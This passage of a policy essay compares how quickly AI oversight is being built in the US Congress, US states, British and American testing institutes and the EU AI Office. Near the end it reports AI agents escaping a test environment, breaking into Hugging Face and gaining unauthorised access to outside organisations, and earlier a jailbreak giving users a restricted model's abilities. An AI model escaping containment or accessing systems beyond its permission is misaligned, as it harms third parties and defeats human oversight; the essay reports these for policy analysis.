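Some of the drafting in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less convincing. Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could justify more danger by promising larger benefits. The government may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which seems backwards because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Firms might refuse the work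 without this protection, but with it, the fear of losing their licence has to keep them careful.

An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation defends private verifiers, arguing that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity. Using them would shorten the building lag, since the government would not have to recruit every inspector. But the government would still need an office to license the verifiers and read their reports. The bill gives this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does little more than define the position. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes this weakness. Developers would pay fees to cover registration costs, but Trahan's summary mentions no wider budget. The June draft, by contrast, had offered the existing testing body $300 million over three years.

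The bill's deadlines suggest how long its institutions would take to build. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of December to write the main rules, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the government licensed a verifier on the day the rules came out, the very large developers would have until the end of December 2028 to retain one, and its first report might not arrive until mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Only the emergency power could plausibly work by then, and the Secretary would have to decide when to use it without advice from verifiers.

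### Party or procedure?

Committee jurisdiction would have caused some delay even if every member of Congress had belonged to the same party. Energy and Commerce has the main responsibility for the FRONTIER Act, but the House also referred it to the Science Committee. Splitting up the June draft eased this problem, but the pieces then had to be recombined. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

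Congress takes long campaign breaks in an election year whichever party is in charge, but the majority's leaders decide whether to keep them. On 13 September the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged Congress to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Three days later Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. These appeals were useful campaign material for Democrats, but Obernolte, a Republican, also wanted a vote soon.

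Another large bipartisan bill gives a rough idea of how much procedure matters. Senate negotiators released a compromise on permits for energy and construction projects on 30 September 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it on 19 November and the House took its final vote on 1 December. The bill ran to more than 400 pages and faced the same election break as the AI bills. Lundquist's *Opposition to permitting bill mounts as House takes up jobs act* reports that it skipped the Senate's committees. But senior senators had been negotiating the bill throughout the two-year Congress, so the two months from its release to the final vote were only the end of the process. Trump also strongly supported it.

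Congress can bypass its usual committee process and calendar when its leaders and the president want a bill. Procedure explains fairly well why the FRONTIER Act had no floor vote by mid-September, eight weeks after its introduction, but it poorly explains why the bill still had none at the start of December. Preemption and the White House were more important obstacles.

Preemption divides both parties. Among Republicans, Blackburn, Fiefia and several governors defended the states, while Trahan and two other Democrats were prepared to override some state laws. Agreeing on preemption would be difficult even in a Congress with one party. It is harder to tell whether the president's resistance to binding rules is partisan. He leads a party, but some of its members sponsored the bill, and a president who opposes AI regulation could block it without any polarisation. Party division therefore explains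 less of the delay before the midterms than one might expect. It may have mattered most by giving Democrats a reason to wait, since they could hope for more power in January.

### The bill after the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, though not by enough to overcome a filibuster or a veto alone. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring cite a figure of 56% from one exit poll and add that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results give politicians a reason to act, but the poll question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many of these voters wanted tests for frontier models and how many were worried about a data centre near their home.

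The first effect on the FRONTIER Act was a disagreement between its authors, Trahan and Obernolte. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", meaning that state laws would survive if they were more protective than the federal one. The July version had set a ceiling, barring states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

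This makes sense for Trahan in the House, where a Democratic majority can pass the bill alone from January. But preemption was the main thing Republicans and technology companies were getting in the original bargain. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a federal floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It largely would for the large developers, at least wherever states choose to go further. The new version could therefore pass the House more easily than the old one but be less likely to become law, because it still needs the votes of four Republican senators and the president's signature.

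Trahan may not intend to finish there. Curry and Lee found that majorities often begin with a partisan bill and then give up the contentious parts. An obvious compromise would be a federal ceiling for a few technical matters, such as the format of incident reports, and a federal floor for everything else. But each round of bargaining adds to the decision lag.

Democrats also disagree among themselves about how to regulate AI. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair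 the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable for harm. A post-election analysis in the National Law Review lists divisions among Democrats over licensing, liability and taxes, and mentions a proposal for a federal charter like a bank's. Several of these ideas could be combined in one law, but a pause on development conflicts with proposals that would let it continue under audits.

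A select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, might settle some of these arguments. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint committee, with members from both chambers, because of the danger from automated AI research. In October Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, would not rule out a select committee. In November, according to Semafor, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee, lost the race for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

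This dispute is almost entirely procedural, since both sides belong to the same party. The case for a new panel depends on its powers, and it would be more useful if it could write a bill. Select committees have often held hearings and written reports without any power to send bills to the floor. A panel like that would shorten the recognition lag, because members would learn about AI in one place, but it might lengthen the decision lag if the ordinary committees waited for its report.

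By early December, Trahan had published a summary of her new version but not the full text. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it and take it through committee again. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write new bills. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

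### California, New York and Illinois

The states have moved faster, though California's first attempt failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

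Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill even though both men are Democrats and their party controlled the legislature. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he expanded it to follow the experts' advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

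SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. It does not require an independent audit or the ability to shut a model down.

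New York's RAISE Act took longer. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York has already opened registration for these developers.

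Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and comes into force at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026, so Newsom's veto probably delayed them by two years.

These laws do better on the timing test than anything in Congress. California's law took effect about 12 months after it was introduced, or 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The states moved quickly partly because their laws require less. A state needs few employees to make companies publish their plans, but checking those plans takes people with access to the companies. The first state to require such checks has put them off until after some forecasters expect AI research to be automated. More states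 may follow, since the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states and a total of 30 governorships.

### The patchwork and the trial run

Technology companies object that the patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that deserves little weight because it rests on the group's own assumptions. Schruers gives a better example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it.

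The frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A developer that can report an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline. Schruers worries about small businesses, but the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file similar paperwork in three states. A more serious argument for federal law is that no state can deal with a catastrophe that crosses its borders or see the classified information that some weapons tests require. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks.

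Fiefia answers the patchwork objection by calling states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act supports this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 almost word for word, as does its rule that every three months large developers send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Its deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, and its yearly audit resembles Illinois's. OpenAI has proposed much the same approach, called "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026) describes as turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones.

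But Congress borrowed from these experiments before they had any results. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Nobody yet knows whether companies' incident reports contain anything they would otherwise have hidden. So far the state laws have been more useful as draft text than as tests of what works, though this still helps with the decision lag because Congress can start from wording that companies already have to follow.

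A federal ceiling would end the states' experiments early. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said of the freeze, and the July summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for its own preemption. A floor would let the experiments continue, although someone would have to decide whether a state law with faster reports but no audits counts as "more protective". A ceiling might still be worth accepting if it were needed to get licensed verifiers and emergency orders, which no state has. But if preemption applied to the existing state laws as soon as the president signed the bill, large developers could go up to a year with no legal duty to publish a safety framework. Congress could easily prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

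## The British and American AI testing bodies

A government that doesn't need a new law can skip most of the decision lag. Britain and the United States both did so in the autumn of 2023, when each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Neither was created by statute. Three years later, the British institute is about to receive a large budget increase. The American one has changed its name twice, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its results.

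### Two quick starts

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, built the British institute from a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million. It therefore opened with researchers already at work, and by June 2024 it had tested one of Anthropic's models before release. The American institute had less to start from. Joe Biden's administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a much older agency within the Commerce Department. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls the November 2023 workshop where NIST began working out what the institute should study. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements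 did not provide for public reporting of test results.

The British institute took about seven months from its launch to test an unreleased model, and the American one took about ten to secure access to such models. The hypothetical office in the timing test took 12 months to build, after 18 months of legislating.

Both offices were quick because they relied on what already existed and on companies' goodwill. Neither could force a developer to hand over a model, but developers had little reason to refuse, because a bad result carried no penalty and the evaluators might find a flaw before a criminal did. In May 2026 the American office, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently gave it versions with their safeguards reduced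 or removed, which show more clearly what a model can do. Without a law, its coverage had grown from two companies to five in under two years.

### The American office under Trump

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mission, which included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The institute's work changed less than the announcement implied. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre's main work was still testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

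CAISI's serious trouble began in April 2026, when the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had moved across the country and given up shares in the company to take the job. He was reportedly removed because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Experts considering government jobs can see what he lost by taking one. His replacement, Chris Fall, signed the new agreements in May, but White House officials then told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

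Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. NIST has only a consultative role, and the text doesn't mention CAISI.

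Officials went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how it worked. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

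There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities to look for. That case does not extend to the procedure, because a company gains no dangerous knowledge from learning how the government chooses trusted partners or what it does when a model scores too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that research centres under contract to the Defense Department assess the standard, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time, but those centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

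About a week after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The centre kept testing models internally. In September Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

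The most recent account is the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November. Two former government officials told its reporter that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The centre had still not resumed publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

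### Money, staff and influence

The British institute's budget is about eight times the American one's according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Most of the difference comes from what they count as American funding. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million a year.

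The British institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table divides the British budget by the American one and by two larger amounts that members of Congress have discussed.

| American funding | Dollars a year | British budget as a multiple |
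|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation | 10 million | 8.9 |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | 15 million | 5.9 |
| Amount in the House bill, H.R. 9363 | 20 million | 4.4 |
| Amount its sponsor thinks necessary | 100 million | 0.9 |

The gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. If the new money covers three years, the institute's annual budget will rise to about £106 million ($142 million).

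Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that the British institute finds more, but companies decide what goes into these documents, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. CAISI has a strong reputation for technical skill. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

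Neither office has regulatory powers, so the British institute's greater influence probably comes from its close ties to the rest of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulation. When it discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, someone who can act on the finding is likely to hear about it soon.

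Industry supports both offices. The trade group techUK had asked for the increase in the British budget, and OpenAI urged the Trump administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Companies may value expert tests and a single contact in government. They may also find it easy to support an office that cannot stop a release, in which case some of this support could disappear if either office gained that power.

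More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, but the agent could have made a major mistake along the way. Evaluators need to examine every step, which takes more staff and access than checking the result.

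### Restricting models without the centre

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred every foreign national from using the models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to ensure compliance. The directive gave no specific details of the danger.

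Mythos is unusually good at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that gave Fable users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

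The administration dealt with OpenAI more gently. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company announced the limited release on 26 June and the public release on 9 July.

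CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on the government's decision to block Anthropic's model or on the later effort to reopen access. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the block, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the block to a contest for influence among people with access to the president, including the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

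The administration could act quickly in these cases because it already had an institution to use. Export controls had a legal basis, a licensing system and officials to run it, all built over decades for other technologies. The order to Anthropic took effect within hours, and even a generously funded testing office could hardly have been faster. The request to OpenAI relied on the company's consent, which was presumably easier to get two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Existing powers may not fit the next danger as well.

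Export controls were also not well suited to this danger, because they sort people by nationality, which has little to do with whether a model's safeguards work. A rule designed for AI could have required Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, or limited the most dangerous functions to vetted users. Instead, American customers lost access to both models, including customers who may have been using them to defend their own systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

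The government also lost a chance to settle whether Amazon's jailbreak made Fable much more dangerous than other public models. CAISI was well placed to compare them, and it could have published a summary once Anthropic had fixed the problem, leaving out anything useful to an attacker. Without that summary, people outside the government cannot tell whether the 18-day suspension prevented an attack or was an overreaction. They also can't rule out that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision.

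Companies had trouble predicting what would happen next. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI came from the White House. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) describes confusion among companies over who was directing policy. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that supports AI safety, thought it appropriate for the government to recall a dangerous model but called this approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. When the rules are unclear, a developer may spend its effort finding out which official is responsible instead of fixing weaknesses before release.

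### What a law would protect

H.R. 9363 would make the centre permanent in law. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in the summer of 2026. It would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from authorising more than $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, supported the larger amount, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, told the committee that the centre could use more resources. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

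The centre exists by executive decision, so another executive decision could abolish it. If it were established by statute, abolishing it would take another law. The same Senate gridlock that makes it hard to create an institution by law would then protect the centre. That protection is the main thing the centre gave up by starting so quickly.

The administration removed a director, stopped the reports and gave the main role in testing to the NSA, but it has not tried to abolish the centre. It could do the same to an office established by law unless that law forbade it. H.R. 9363 would mostly secure what the centre already does. A stronger version could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 90 days, and require the president to get the centre's opinion before restricting a model. Each of these clauses would give someone in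 Congress or the White House another reason to object, so a stronger bill would probably take longer to pass.

Britain's AI testing institute has so far operated without a statute. Sunak's Conservatives founded it, and the Labour governments that followed kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and increased its funding. Its security depends on agreement between the main parties. This works well while they agree, but a prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could close it.

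The British example also supports keeping a testing body close to the executive. Leung can take results directly to the prime minister, whereas CAISI tested a dangerous model and had little influence on what happened to it. A White House official said CAISI's leaders were moved because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Much of the evidence about cyberattacks and weapons is secret, so an office cut off from the security agencies would have only part of it.

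Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass the president or the industry. Burns's dismissal makes this plausible, since a director who can lose the job in four days has a strong reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. But the centre's place in the government matters less than who controls its reports. The president's advisers could see an assessment first without having the power to suppress it. At present the centre does not publish its assessments and has little influence. Moving to the White House could at least give it more influence, but it could also leave a small office in the Commerce Department with three fewer senior people.

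## The European Union's AI Act and AI Office

Unlike Britain and the United States, which set up their AI testing offices without a statute, the European Union started by writing one, which took more than three years. The resulting AI Act is the most complete AI law in force. It covers chatbots, hiring software, medical devices and frontier models, and it binds foreign companies whose systems people use in Europe. Its scope and the time it took make it a good test of slow, broad lawmaking.

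An EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, each adopt a position. They then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The table combines dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* with the application dates given by the law firm CMS. Months are rounded, so they don't always add up.

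| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – | 0 |
| Council adopts its position | 6 December 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 6 | 26 |
| Council and Parliament agree | 9 December 2023 | 6 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 | 39 |
| Bans on the worst uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 6 | 45 |
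| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 6 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 | 63 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (first set for August 2026) | 16 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028 (first set for August 2027) | 8 | 87 |

The decision lag was 39 months, more than twice the 18 assumed for the hypothetical testing office. The Act took this long despite broad support. Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it unanimously, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. The member states reached a common position only after half that time had passed. After the political agreement, it took another eight months to finish the technical drafting, hold the formal votes and complete a legal and linguistic check of the text,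 which the EU publishes in 24 languages.

### What ChatGPT changed

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, required transparency for some others, and left uses such as spam filtering alone. This approach works badly for a model that can do thousands of things, because its developer may not know which of them a customer will use it for.

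*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) argues that general-purpose AI was already under discussion before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, contrary to the usual account that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped shape these rules, so he has an interest in defending them. But the dates he gives support him. The institute and others pointed out the gap in the rules on general-purpose AI in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that November that such systems might need separate treatment, and France took up the idea in 2022. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted within a week of ChatGPT's release, already contained some duties for their developers.

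ChatGPT made the gap obvious and led to a much stronger remedy. Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* describes how ChatGPT disrupted Parliament's debate. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate layers of rules for general-purpose AI and for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the largest member states, opposed binding rules for foundation models and wanted codes of conduct instead. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that this change of position could cause the whole Act to fail, because a new Council presidency was due in January and a new Parliament in the summer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) blames lobbying by large technology companies for some of the resistance. The last trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the question of foundation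 models within the first 22 hours. Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, according to Agence Europe.

Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most open-source models have lighter duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

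The EU rewrote its law while the technology was changing and agreed on the new rules only 12 months after ChatGPT's release, but no one could enforce them for another 32 months.

### Leaving the details for later

The Act leaves much of its detail to documents that are easier to revise than a law, as Collingridge advised. For high-risk systems, these documents are technical standards from Europe's standards organisations. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act.

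The Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose models. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for those models took effect. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show compliance until there are standards. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

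The code was finished less than a year after the Act entered into force, but the standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. The code concerns a few dozen companies with similar products, and one office organised the drafting. The standards, by contrast, have to define "accuracy" and "risk management" for a hiring tool, a border check and a lift, and be consistent with each product's existing safety standards.

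### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement and six months before the Act came into force. It followed the timing test by recruiting while the law was still in its final stages.

The AI Office was slow to recruit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in European Business Review that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff in December 2023 but advertised its first legal and policy posts only about a year later. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. It also found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for that institute within a year.

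By June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The total overstates how many work on oversight, because it includes people who work on robotics, health and promoting innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and safety, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Voss wanted at least 200 in those units.

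Unlike the British and American testing bodies, the Office is backed by legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through the Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks, take models off the European market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

In the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, developers had duties that it could not enforce. This mattered when European institutions pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos. The company declined a meeting with members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson could say only that the Commission would get access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI voluntarily offered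 access to its own new model. During that year, the Office depended on companies' goodwill as much as the British institute did.

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

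Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).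 If so, a legal duty to report incidents shortens the recognition lag less than one would hope.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It largely exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means the regulator can act only after a model has escaped. The negotiators in 2023 were thinking mainly about products, and some of the most serious dangers in 2026 come from models that have not been released. If a court sided with the companies, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover unreleased models.

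Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. By early December, the Commission had officially only sent requests for information, and had not announced a fine or withdrawn a model. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to go further and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. The second demand seems more urgent, because a fine based on a company's own account of its safety is sound only if that account is accurate.

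### The Digital Omnibus

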